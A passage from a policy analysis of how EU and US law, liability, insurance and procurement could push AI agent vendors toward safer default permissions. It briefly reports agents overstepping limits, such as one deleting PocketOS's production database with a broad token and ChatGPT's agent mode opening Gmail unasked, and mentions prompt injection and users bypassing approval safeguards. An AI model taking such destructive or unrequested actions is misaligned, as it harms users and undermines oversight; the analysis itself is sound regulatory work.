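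Products already on the market in December 2027 are exempt from the main duties until the manufacturer makes a "substantial modification". A security fix normally doesn't count, but a new feature can if it changes the product's purpose or increases the risk. Coding agents gain features so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long. A manufacturer would have to assess a change like Anthropic's switch from approval prompts to automated review, because it altered who decides whether a command runs.

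A modification may still leave an old default in place. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that modifying an older product doesn't require its manufacturer to bring the whole product into compliance. It is unclear whether a vendor that adds a calendar tool in 2028 must also reconsider the shell access it has offered since 2025.

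### Four kinds of agent software

| Example | Does the Act apply? | Who is responsible? | What is unclear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid coding agent installed on a laptop | Yes | The vendor | How much it may do without asking |
| An agent offered only through a website | Usually not | Nobody under this Act | What happens if the vendor adds an app |
| A non-commercial open-source library | Not as a commercial product | Nobody, or a steward with lighter duties | When free software becomes commercial |
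| A product that a company builds on that library and sells for installation | Yes | The company selling it | How closely it must examine the library's defaults |

For an installed agent, the product can include software on the vendor's servers. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an analysis by a security firm, lists three conditions for this: the processing happens at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed the software or had it designed. Claude Code's classifier probably meets all three, so Anthropic would have to include it in the risk assessment. A vendor that rents another company's model would more likely have to treat that model as an outside dependency and check it in proportion to the risk.

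The same agent usually falls outside the Act if people can use it only through a website. According to Orrick, the test in the final guidance is whether the user receives software to operate on their own side. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), was less clear because it treated remote access much like a download when discussing how software reaches the market. A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, regulates how cloud providers above a certain size manage security risk, but it doesn't require each product to have a secure default.

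This boundary doesn't match the risk well. Whether the Act covers ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail without asking, may depend on whether the user reached it through a website or an installed app. The token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database came from a hosting service, which is probably also outside the Act. A vendor could move an agent entirely into the cloud to avoid the duty. That would protect the user's laptop, but not the email and code repositories the agent can reach with the user's tokens.

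The library is outside the main rules if its developers don't make money from it. Publishing the code in a public repository or accepting company funding for its development doesn't count as commercial supply. According to Orrick, a project can also sell optional support or display a donation link. It becomes commercial if the developers charge for the software, use it to sell something else, or require users to provide personal data for reasons unrelated to security or compatibility.

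Deep Agents would be a difficult case because a company, LangChain, publishes it. If LangChain uses the free library to sell other services, the Act may treat the company as a manufacturer. OpenClaw is more likely to count as non-commercial, but any company that sells its own version for customers to install would have to meet the full requirements. MCP's specification is a document, not software, so the Act wouldn't require its maintainers to make authorization mandatory.

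A company that builds a product on a library can't blame the library's defaults. The European Commission says that a component's manufacturer is responsible only for the settings it ships, and that whoever builds the final product decides how to configure it. Under the Act, a company selling an agent based on Deep Agents would therefore have a legal duty to decide what the agent can do when no file rule matches, a choice that LangChain leaves to developers.

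The company must also check the library itself. The European Union suggests looking at the library's history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases and running additional tests. A database search alone would probably miss a permissive default, such as an unrestricted shell, because maintainers, including OpenClaw's, often don't consider such defaults vulnerabilities.

### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

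The Act calls an organisation an open-source software steward if it provides sustained support for free software that companies use in their products, plays a main role in keeping the project viable, and doesn't sell the software. A foundation that governs a popular agent library would be a typical steward. An individual can't be one, because the category covers only legal persons, such as companies and foundations.

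A steward must have a written security policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that it is involved, report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. It doesn't have to meet Annex I's requirements, so it can keep a permissive default. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking the rules. A steward also can't give the software the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product complies.

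Orrick explains that a company with a free community version and a paid version is a steward for the first and a manufacturer for the second, even if the code is almost identical. The company could therefore give the paid version a secure default and leave the free one with broad permissions, though maintaining two defaults may be more trouble than changing both.

These exemptions protect volunteers, which was Moore's main concern about liability for free software. But they also mean that the secure-default duty doesn't protect someone who installs a free agent directly, although it does protect someone who buys a product built on the same code. This gap is largest for finished assistants like OpenClaw, whose users include many people who wouldn't know which settings to change.

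### Must an agent ask before it acts?

The Act does not forbid agents from running commands without approval. The European Commission says only that the default must be secure in light of the product's purpose, its foreseeable use and the risk assessment. Its example is a cryptographic library that ships with outdated algorithms switched off. Few buyers need those algorithms, and those who do can turn them on. Shell access is a harder case because it is much of the reason people install a coding agent.

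A manufacturer might therefore argue that the requirement doesn't apply. The Act allows this when a requirement is incompatible with the nature of the product, provided the manufacturer gives a clear justification and deals with the risk in other ways, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users. If authorities accepted this argument too easily, the duty would have little effect, since any vendor could say its agent is meant to work without interruption.

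The July 2026 guidance makes that defence harder. As Orrick explains, a manufacturer can't justify a risk by citing its costs, commercial strategy or risk tolerance. If the available safeguards aren't enough, it may have to change the product's design or purpose. A vendor couldn't defend a permissive default by saying its users would otherwise move to a rival, even though security economics suggests this is often the real reason.

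Warnings have limits too. SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a control system whose manual tells customers to use it only on trusted networks. That instruction doesn't replace a login on the control interface, although a real and well-documented restriction on where customers use the product can be part of the assessment. OpenClaw's rule of one trusted operator per gateway has the same weakness, because an assistant that reads email will foreseeably encounter text from strangers.

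A vendor also cannot avoid this duty simply by describing its product as a tool for experts. The European Commission warns that ordinary people may use tools intended for professionals, and that manufacturers must account for such use if it is foreseeable. OpenClaw has already spread to the general public, so its maintainers could hardly call such use unforeseeable.

Codex's default would be fairly easy to defend, because its sandbox lets the agent do useful work while limiting the effects of an attack. Anthropic could defend automated review with its own experiment, in which the classifier did far better than human testers. A regulator might reply that the classifier should be compared with a sandbox instead. An unrestricted shell with no sandbox, reviewer or approval prompt would be the hardest default to justify, especially since OpenClaw's maintainers have shown that all three safeguards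 are possible.

In a playbook for small manufacturers, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), recommends stricter defaults than the Act's wording requires. It calls for "the most secure configuration reasonably possible", with protections active from installation until the user deliberately reduces them. To apply least privilege, it advises manufacturers to refuse access by default, allow only the necessary actions and network paths, and make any extra access temporary. This would favour a sandbox that grants extra access for particular tasks. But the playbook isn't legal guidance, and "reasonably possible" is almost as open to interpretation as "secure".

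Vendors could probably keep the bypass flag under the Act. The European Commission accepts that manufacturers may let users remove security functions, as long as the manufacturers assess the risk, take measures against it and provide suitable instructions. A vendor would still have to consider how many people use the option. Anthropic could hardly treat bypassing as an unforeseeable use, since its own figures show how common it is.

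The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities may matter as much as the duty to supply a secure default. Everyone in the industry knows about prompt injection, and nobody can rule it out. If it counts as an exploitable vulnerability, the ban, read literally, would keep every agent off the market, which legislators surely did not intend. The European Commission, however, says that exploitability depends partly on the access an attacker needs and on whether other controls already reduce the danger. Narrow permissions and a sandbox are such controls, so a vendor that has them would have a better case that an injected instruction can't do serious harm.

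None of these readings is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Jones Day expects authorities to look to the Commission's guidance for a consistent reading. The guidance leaves for later how the Act relates to the EU's AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act deals with that overlap mainly for high-risk AI systems, whose makers must consider attacks such as data poisoning. Most coding agents are unlikely to be in that category.

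Technical standards could make the duty more precise. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU had recognised none for this Act by the end of July 2026, although several drafts for particular products were well advanced. The Commission has also requested general standards for products that have no specific standard. Coding agents will probably depend on these general standards, which may include little about shells or approval prompts.

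### The case for a mandate

The European Union justifies the Act on the grounds that products have too many vulnerabilities and users lack the information to choose safer ones, two problems familiar from security economics. The EU also notes that an attacker can use a relatively unimportant product to get into other systems. That harm is an externality because it can fall on people other than the buyer, so better information for buyers wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

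A mandate can also remove the competitive penalty for restricting agents. In the simple model, a vendor that restricted its agent lost 20% of its users if a rival stayed permissive. If every vendor had to restrict, perhaps only 2% would give up on agents. The cost to the vendor would fall to $4 per user, and it would be willing to restrict once it bore more than 4% of the losses, down from 40%. The Act can't remove the whole penalty while cloud agents and free projects remain outside it.

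The rule should also be the same across the EU, because member states can't add their own security requirements for selling these products. This helps small vendors, who would otherwise have to follow different rules in each country. ENISA argues that people "should not need technical expertise to achieve baseline security". The earlier finding that few developers changed GitHub's permissive setting when they could supports this.

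The CE mark may help buyers less, because for an ordinary coding agent it mostly means that the manufacturer has assessed its own product and declared it compliant. Anderson complained that vendors seeking security certification could choose a lenient evaluator, and under self-assessment they need no outside evaluator at all. An authority can inspect the risk assessment afterwards, but it needs staff who can judge arguments about an agent's permissions.

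### The case against

Critics object that manufacturers can't tell what the Act requires. In *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, asked the Commission to confirm that patches are necessary only for vulnerabilities that affect security in a product's intended use. The request was about updates, but the same worry applies to defaults. The final guidance includes 67 examples and use cases, but SCHUTZWERK observes that it repeatedly makes the answer depend on the facts of each company's product.

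Moore's warning about regulators who don't know what minimum standard to set also applies here. The right minimum for an agent depends on its task and the available safeguards, and it has changed quickly. A vague rule can at least accommodate those changes. If the Act had required approval for every shell command, it would have written into law a safeguard that missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

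Vague rules may instead encourage vendors to add whatever is easiest to document. An approval prompt takes little work to build, is easy to show in a screenshot and lets the vendor say that the user made the decision. But ENISA warns that hard-to-use security features lead to insecure workarounds, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about prompts. A vendor could then have good compliance documents while many customers run its agent with no checks at all.

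Because the Act requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable human behaviour, an authority could ask for evidence that people read approval prompts and notice dangerous requests. If a vendor's own tests had shown that people miss most dangerous commands, it would struggle to argue that prompts control the risk well. It is uncertain whether authorities will ask for such evidence, and a vendor that has never tested its prompts may find them easier to defend than one that has published its results.

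Compliance will burden small companies most. ENISA says they usually lack money, time and security specialists, and cyberresilienceact.eu reports that awareness of the Act has grown faster than the ability to comply with it. A two-person company selling an agent has to produce a risk assessment and technical documentation, and support the product for at least five years unless people are likely to use it for less. The Act spares small companies fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline but doesn't exempt them from the main requirements. Some may stop selling in the EU, as a supplier can in Tsoy's model.

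How this burden compares with the benefit won't be clear until the Act's main duties apply. Researchers could measure the benefit by recording the default permissions of installed agents and of agents available only through a website, now and again in 2028. If the Act works, the installed agents should become more restrictive than the website-only ones, unless vendors change both at once. Researchers would also need to count how many users turn the new restrictions off, because stricter defaults protect only the users who keep them.

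## Liability: card fraud rules, the EU Product Liability Directive and insurance

Liability rules, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, let companies decide which precautions are worth the cost. This should suit AI agents, since the right permissions depend on the task. But liability affects a vendor's choice of default permissions only if the law covers the losses agents cause and the vendor has to pay for them.

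### What happened when card losses moved

American payment cards are a rare case where losses moved from one group of companies to another on a known date. The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data for every payment, so thieves can copy it. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes a copy nearly useless at a terminal that reads chips. This protection required banks to issue chip cards and shops to buy new terminals. But banks generally bore the losses from in-person fraud, so shops had little reason to buy them.

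Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, describe how the card networks changed who pays for counterfeit card fraud on 1 October 2015. From then on, the shop paid if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop couldn't read the chip. Otherwise the bank generally still paid. No government required the change, which the networks had announced three to four years earlier. Petrol stations had until October 2020.

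Shops responded quickly. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 US locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million, about 80% of storefronts, in June 2019. The Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, reports that chip payments grew from less than 5% of in-person card spending in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, excluding prepaid cards. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since many other countries had already switched, but the new rule gave shops a strong reason to switch sooner.

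The effect on fraud is less clear. According to Visa, counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at shops that had finished upgrading and by 62% across all shops between the third quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2019. The 62% is the better measure, because thieves could take copied cards to shops without chip terminals. Visa had promoted chip cards, however, and these are its own figures. The Kansas City Fed's figures for debit cards, which Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, extended to 2023, are less encouraging:

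| Counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that traditionally used signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 | $8.00 |
| Networks that traditionally use PINs, such as Star | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 | $2.20 |

Visa's figures include credit cards and stop in early 2019, so the two sets don't directly contradict each other. But the improvement on the signature networks had disappeared by 2021, possibly because thieves put damaged chips on fake cards so that terminals read the stripe instead.

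Fraud also grew online, where the new rule didn't apply. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, surveyed the card networks and found that in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The new rule may have driven criminals online, but it probably explains only part of the increase, because online shopping was growing too. A second Kansas City Fed analysis also found that the rate of online debit fraud rose faster in the two years before the change than in the two years after it. On the signature networks, it rose by $2.60 per $10,000 before the change and by less than $2 afterwards.

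Hayashi and colleagues found that shops' loss rate on in-person signature payments was six times as high in the first year of the rule as two years earlier. Some of these shops had already bought chip terminals but were still waiting for certification, a delay that mostly affected small and medium-sized businesses. Visa later stopped banks from charging shops for counterfeit fraud under $25.

Visa's rule also encouraged chips but not PINs, because it didn't shift losses from lost or stolen cards. Many countries combine the two, which protects stolen cards as well as copied ones, but American credit cards mostly went without PINs. On the signature debit networks, fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000. A liability rule for agents that covered deleted files but not leaked ones could similarly lead vendors to add an undo button and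 leave network access open.

Card networks also had two advantages that courts lack. They could usually tell from the payment record whether the shop had read the chip, and they could take the money back from the shop without a lawsuit. A similar rule for agents might make the vendor pay if it shipped no sandbox, and the deployer pay if it turned the sandbox off. But no organisation has the power to move money between vendors and deployers, so the victim usually has to sue.

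### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable without fault. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. An older agent can still come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it, because the modified version counts as a new product.

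Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Germany had published its law in October, while Austria had only a ministry draft and no bill before parliament. EU law generally doesn't let a person enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if Austria's law is late, an injured consumer there may have to rely on the old rules, under which it was disputed whether software was a product.

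The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), settles that dispute by treating software as a product whether people install it or use it through a website. This makes the directive broader than the Cyber Resilience Act, which usually doesn't cover agents available only through a browser. The manufacturer may be the developer or a company that sells the agent under its own name. A company that gives the software away as part of its business can still be liable.

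The EU Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially, so someone who installs OpenClaw directly and loses files would probably have no claim under it. A company that builds a commercial assistant on the same code is liable for defects in that code, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

#### When is a permissive default a defect?

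A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. The directive doesn't mention agents' permissions, so courts will have to decide whether people can expect an assistant to ask before it deletes a folder. Several of the directive's rules would help a person who argued that they can:

- The manufacturer must allow for foreseeable misuse, including mistakes people make when they lose concentration. A vendor whose only safeguard is a long series of approval prompts would have trouble blaming a tired user.
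- Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the manual about running the agent only on a spare machine wouldn't be enough.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.
- If the product is defective, an attack by a third party doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. This could cover prompt injection.

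Manufacturers can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence would be weak for prompt injection, which researchers and vendors have described in detail.

The directive also bars courts from finding a product defective merely because a better version exists, so a vendor can tighten its default permissions without conceding that the old ones were defective. Without this rule, a cautious lawyer might advise the vendor to leave the defaults alone.

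#### Proving it

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be hard for someone whose only evidence is a missing folder and a model's explanation of what happened. But once they make a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. From December 2027, those rules could include the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to supply products with secure default settings.

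If the case is still too complex to prove in the usual way, the person has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. One example in the directive is a claim that would require someone to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### Family photographs and a production database

Suppose a parent asks a commercial assistant to free up space on the family computer, and it permanently deletes a folder containing 15 years of photographs. The directive covers the destruction of private data, so the parent can claim. Januschewsky notes that the new rules also abolish the €500 deductible for property damage, which matters for small claims. The vendor can't reduce the claim through its terms of service, because the directive doesn't allow contracts to limit or exclude this liability.

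The parent has a fairly good argument that the assistant was defective. People often ask for more disk space, and few would expect to permanently lose their photographs as a result. The vendor might reply that the parent approved the deletion. A court could reduce the compensation if the parent was at fault, but it would have to consider whether the prompt made clear which files would be deleted.

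Even if the parent wins, the payment may be small. If a copy exists elsewhere and costs nothing to retrieve, there may be no loss to compensate. If there is no copy, the vendor must pay for material losses such as the bill from a data recovery firm. Most of the family's loss is the sentimental value of the photographs, and national law decides whether the family gets anything for that.

This liability may cost a vendor little. To use invented figures, if one user in 10,000 loses photographs each year and is paid €400 for a recovery attempt, the average cost is four cents per user per year. With compensation of €5,000, it would be 50 cents. In the earlier model, a restrictive default cost the vendor about $10 per user in lost business, so these claims alone wouldn't justify one. They could justify keeping deleted files for 30 days, which costs very little and doesn't interrupt users.

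If an agent deletes a company's production database, as happened at PocketOS, the company can't claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons. A self-employed person who lost the same database couldn't claim either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately. The directive also excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to property or data that the directive covers, so the company's customers couldn't claim for a wasted trip or a cancelled booking.

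| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photographs | Yes, though mainly the material cost |
| Deletes photographs that the owner also uses for work | No |
| Deletes a company's production database | No |
| Sends a user's savings to a fraudster | No, because this is pure economic loss |
| Publishes private emails | Not by itself, though data protection law may apply |
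| Turns off the heating in winter, so that a pipe bursts in a private home | Yes, if a defect caused it |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also points out that the directive does not cover financial losses. It therefore adds very little to the liability of a company that sells coding agents to businesses, even though these agents often have the most powerful permissions. The directive matters more for household assistants, especially once they control physical devices.

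Companies can still sue under their contracts or under national negligence laws. A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to make some of these claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

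### Claims in the United States

A US business whose agent destroys a database would normally first seek compensation under its contract with the vendor, but the liability caps in vendors' standard terms mean it would recover little. US courts usually enforce these caps between businesses, although many states make exceptions for fraud, deliberate harm or gross negligence. A permissive default that the vendor openly documented is unlikely to be fraud. Gross negligence is possible if the vendor knew that its safeguards often failed, but it is hard to prove.

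The business might instead try to sue outside the contract, for negligence or a defective product, but the economic loss rule often blocks these claims. In most states, someone who has lost only money, with no injury or damage to other property, can't recover it this way. Courts developed the rule partly because companies can divide financial risks between themselves by contract, and partly because one accident can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people.

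The first reason doesn't apply to strangers, but the rule often blocks their claims too. After a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of people out of their homes, local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover purely financial losses in negligence. Drivers who arrive to collect rental cars and find their bookings gone would face a similar obstacle.

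The business could argue that the deleted data was property. American courts have disagreed about this, mostly in insurance disputes over whether lost data counts as physical damage. Treating data as property would remove one of the main obstacles to claims over destructive agents, although the contract's cap could still apply.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to deployers as well as vendors, so a company in PocketOS's position couldn't defend itself against its own customers' claims by blaming only the agent. But the law doesn't create a new right to compensation, and it leaves the economic loss rule and contractual caps in place. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it, and can argue that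 someone else was partly at fault.

Claims over physical harm are more likely to succeed. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed in a case about a teenager's death. The ruling suggests that courts may treat AI software as a product, but it doesn't help a business with a purely financial loss. There seems to be no leading American ruling yet on who pays when an agent misuses permissions it had by default.

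In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported a later bipartisan push to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. The senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

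The Kansas City Fed notes that US federal rules limit a debit card holder's loss to $50 if the holder reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. This protection may not help someone who lets an agent use their account. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their credentials will bear the resulting losses.

The bank's position has some logic, because the customer chose to share the credentials and the bank can't tell whether the customer wanted a given payment. It would also give customers a reason to use an agent with a spending limit. But the warning doesn't make the agent's vendor pay for a bad default, and most customers can't judge how likely their agent is to make a mistake.

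### Makers who can't pay

Liability gives a company little incentive to prevent harm that would far exceed its assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a start-up has €200,000 and sells an agent with a 1% annual chance of causing €5 million of harm. The expected harm is €50,000 a year, but the start-up expects to pay only €2,000 because it can't lose more than it has. Even if it is legally liable for all the harm, it bears only 4% of the expected cost, below the 10% at which the vendor in the earlier model would restrict its default.

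Giving the start-up a larger share of the liability wouldn't help, because it has no more money to lose. The EU's directive lets member states set up schemes to compensate victims of insolvent manufacturers. These schemes help victims, but they give a small vendor no reason to change its default permissions unless they charge riskier companies more. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, which might then refuse to handle a dangerous product.

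Governments could also require vendors to carry liability insurance, as drivers must. A start-up would then pay for the expected harm through its premium before any accident, provided that the insurer could measure that harm. But if insurers could not tell safe agents from dangerous ones, the requirement could also drive out small companies whose agents are safe.

### When several companies share the blame

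An agent's mistake can involve the model, the framework, a connected tool and a token from another service. In the PocketOS case, each company could point to something another had done. Under the EU's directive, if two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies then divide the cost among themselves under national law.

This spares the victim from working out each company's share, but it doesn't make every company in the chain liable. There must still be at least one defective product or component. The directive distinguishes tools a manufacturer supplies or approves from tools it merely makes it possible to connect. A vendor that includes a calendar server in its agent can be liable for a defect in that server. If the user connects an unknown MCP server, the vendor normally isn't liable for that server's defects,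 but a court can still consider whether the agent was safe to use with foreseeable add-ons.

Victims will probably sue the richest company they can. A large model maker might respond by requiring safer defaults from everyone who builds on its model, which could reach small vendors that regulators overlook. It might also charge all these developers for risks that only a few create. The directive allows a manufacturer to agree not to reclaim compensation from a small software company whose component it uses. This protects small suppliers but weakens their incentive to choose safe defaults.

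### Too much caution, and users who remove protections

Liability can also make vendors too careful, as in the earlier model, because they bear only part of the friction. In Europe, this risk is greater for household assistants than for coding agents, because the directive excludes most of the losses that coding agents cause. For coding agents, too little liability looks like the bigger problem.

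The Product Liability Directive, like the Cyber Resilience Act, may also lead vendors to favour approval prompts, because the prompts produce a record that the user agreed. But its rule on foreseeable lapses of concentration gives European courts a reason not to accept such a record automatically.

Deciding who should pay is harder when a user has turned the protections off. A developer who starts Claude Code with its "dangerously-skip-permissions" flag has received a clear warning and made a choice. The directive lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and a vendor would have a strong case for applying that rule to the developer. The case would be weaker if the safe setting was so tiresome that most users switched it off, because the vendor could have foreseen that they would.

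If the harm falls on someone else, the user's choice matters less. Suppose a user disables the sandbox and the agent deletes a housemate's files. Under the directive, the maker of a defective product owes the housemate full compensation even if the user's act contributed to the loss. But a court might decide that the product wasn't defective, because it was safe until the user changed it. The housemate would then have to claim against the user under ordinary national law.

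These disputes would be easier to settle if agents kept a reliable record of who changed each permission and when. The card networks had something similar in their payment records. The directive lets either side ask a court to order disclosure of evidence, so a vendor could also use such a record to defend itself.

### Can insurers put a price on permissions?

Insurance could give companies a reason to restrict agents before an accident. Suppose a company's agent has a token for its whole hosting account, and there is a 2% chance each year of a €500,000 loss. An insurer would need at least €10,000 a year to cover this risk. If a narrower token and an independent backup reduced the risk to a 1% chance of a €50,000 loss, the insurer would need only €500. It could then discount the premium by up to €9,500, which would probably be more than both precautions cost.

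Most insurers don't yet price agents this way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that most coverage is "silent", meaning that existing cyber or liability policies neither mention AI agents nor exclude them. Trout's employer specialises in insuring AI and so has an interest in the conclusion that ordinary policies are inadequate. Even so, a company with silent coverage pays the same premium whatever its agent can do, so the policy doesn't reward it for using a safer one.

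There is also some evidence that insurers underestimate the risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported having mature controls for autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so their results can be compared only roughly.

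Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the company with the whole loss, which gives it a stronger reason to restrict its agent than silent coverage does. But the exclusion has this effect only if the company notices it, and victims are worse off if the company can't pay. Policies that explicitly cover agents exist, but Trout and colleagues describe them as early and inconsistent.

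Under one proposal, insurers would ask about an agent's safeguards, test the agent by trying to make it fail, and set premiums accordingly. They would also use a standard rating schedule, like those they use for fire risk. The schedule could give credit for read-only tokens, a sandbox and backups that the agent can't delete. There is a precedent in cyber-insurance, where many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) after ransomware losses rose around 2020.

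Permissions are harder to check than a login system because they change easily. A company could pass an inspection and give its agent an administrator's token the next day. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to monitor customers' controls. This would make premiums more accurate, but companies may not want a supplier to report on them to their insurer. A model provider also may not be able to see what a token allows, since the token may be stored on the customer's computer.

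Past claims are also a poor guide to premiums because agents change so fast. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. By the time an insurer had collected several years of claims, the agents involved would be obsolete. Tests of current agents can partly replace claims data, but they are more useful for estimating how often an agent fails than how much each failure will cost.

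Insurers fear many simultaneous claims from AI agents, as they do in cyber-insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty update could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. They recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of these providers until someone can model the risk. This exclusion would create difficult disputes. If an update makes an agent more error-prone and it deletes a database using an overly broad token, the insurer could argue that the model caused the loss, which the policy excludes, while the customer blames the token.

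Insurance also leaves out any harm that nobody has to pay for. An insurer covering a company's own data would offer a discount for better backups, because they would reduce what it pays out for lost data. Liability insurance would cover harm to the company's customers only if they could win compensation. If the economic loss rule prevents a driver from suing over a missing booking, the insurer has no reason to charge the company more for putting that booking at risk.

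## Procurement: US federal software rules and corporate buyers

A large customer can demand safer settings before anything goes wrong, without waiting for a court or an insurer to act. It can refuse to buy an agent that starts with broad permissions, and it can afford tests that narrow the gap between what it knows about the agent and what the vendor knows. If the vendor then ships the same default to everyone, small customers get protection they could not have negotiated themselves.

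### One version or two

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a vendor has 100,000 ordinary users, and a government department will sign a contract only if the agent starts with restrictive permissions. In the earlier model, restricting the default for everyone costs the vendor $10 per user in lost business and saves it $2 in liability, for a net cost of $800,000 a year. The vendor could instead maintain a separate version for the department. A vendor that wants the contract will restrict the public default only if maintaining that second version costs more than $800,000 a year.

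It will usually cost far less, because a default is often one line in a settings file. The vendor can ship a locked-down enterprise edition and keep the permissive one for everyone else. Anthropic has already run two defaults at once, because its enterprise plans moved to auto mode later than its other plans.

The contract may still help other users if it pays for a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, since a good sandbox is expensive to build but copying it costs little. If the sandbox is unobtrusive enough that only 1% of users would leave, turning it on for everyone costs the vendor $2 per user, and the vendor saves just enough in liability to cover that.

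Both outcomes were possible under a US rule from 2007. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, told agencies to use a common secure configuration on computers running Windows XP and Vista. It also recommended that contracts require suppliers to certify that their programs worked with those settings and that programs for ordinary users ran without administrator privileges. Microsoft didn't have to change what home users received. But a supplier that rewrote its program to run without those privileges would presumably have sold the same program to everyone, because maintaining two versions would have cost more.

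### Attesting to a process

The next major federal effort concerned how companies develop software, not how they configure it. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software used by many agencies. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify secure development practices. In September 2022, OMB told agencies to get a signed statement from each software producer that it followed these practices.

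Producers made the statement on a "Common Form" from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). They had to confirm, for example, that they protected the systems they built software on, tracked where its components came from and checked it for vulnerabilities. The process took effect across the government only in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

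A vendor could truthfully sign this form and sell an agent that runs any command without asking. Its engineers might protect their own accounts, review every change and test the code thoroughly, and the agent would still run any command because they designed it that way. Under NIST's framework, developers should give software secure default settings, but they decide which settings are secure. The form also exempted free software that agencies downloaded themselves, so it wouldn't have covered OpenClaw if an agency employee had installed it.

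| | Development process | Product setting |
|---|---|---|
| Typical requirement | Check code for vulnerabilities before release | Run commands only in a sandbox |
| Evidence | A signed statement, perhaps with internal records | A test of the product |
| What it can miss | A dangerous default that the vendor chose deliberately | A flaw in the code that enforces the setting |

A buyer needs both kinds of requirement. The OpenClaw advisories show how often coding errors can cause restrictions to fail, and better development practices might have prevented some of those errors.

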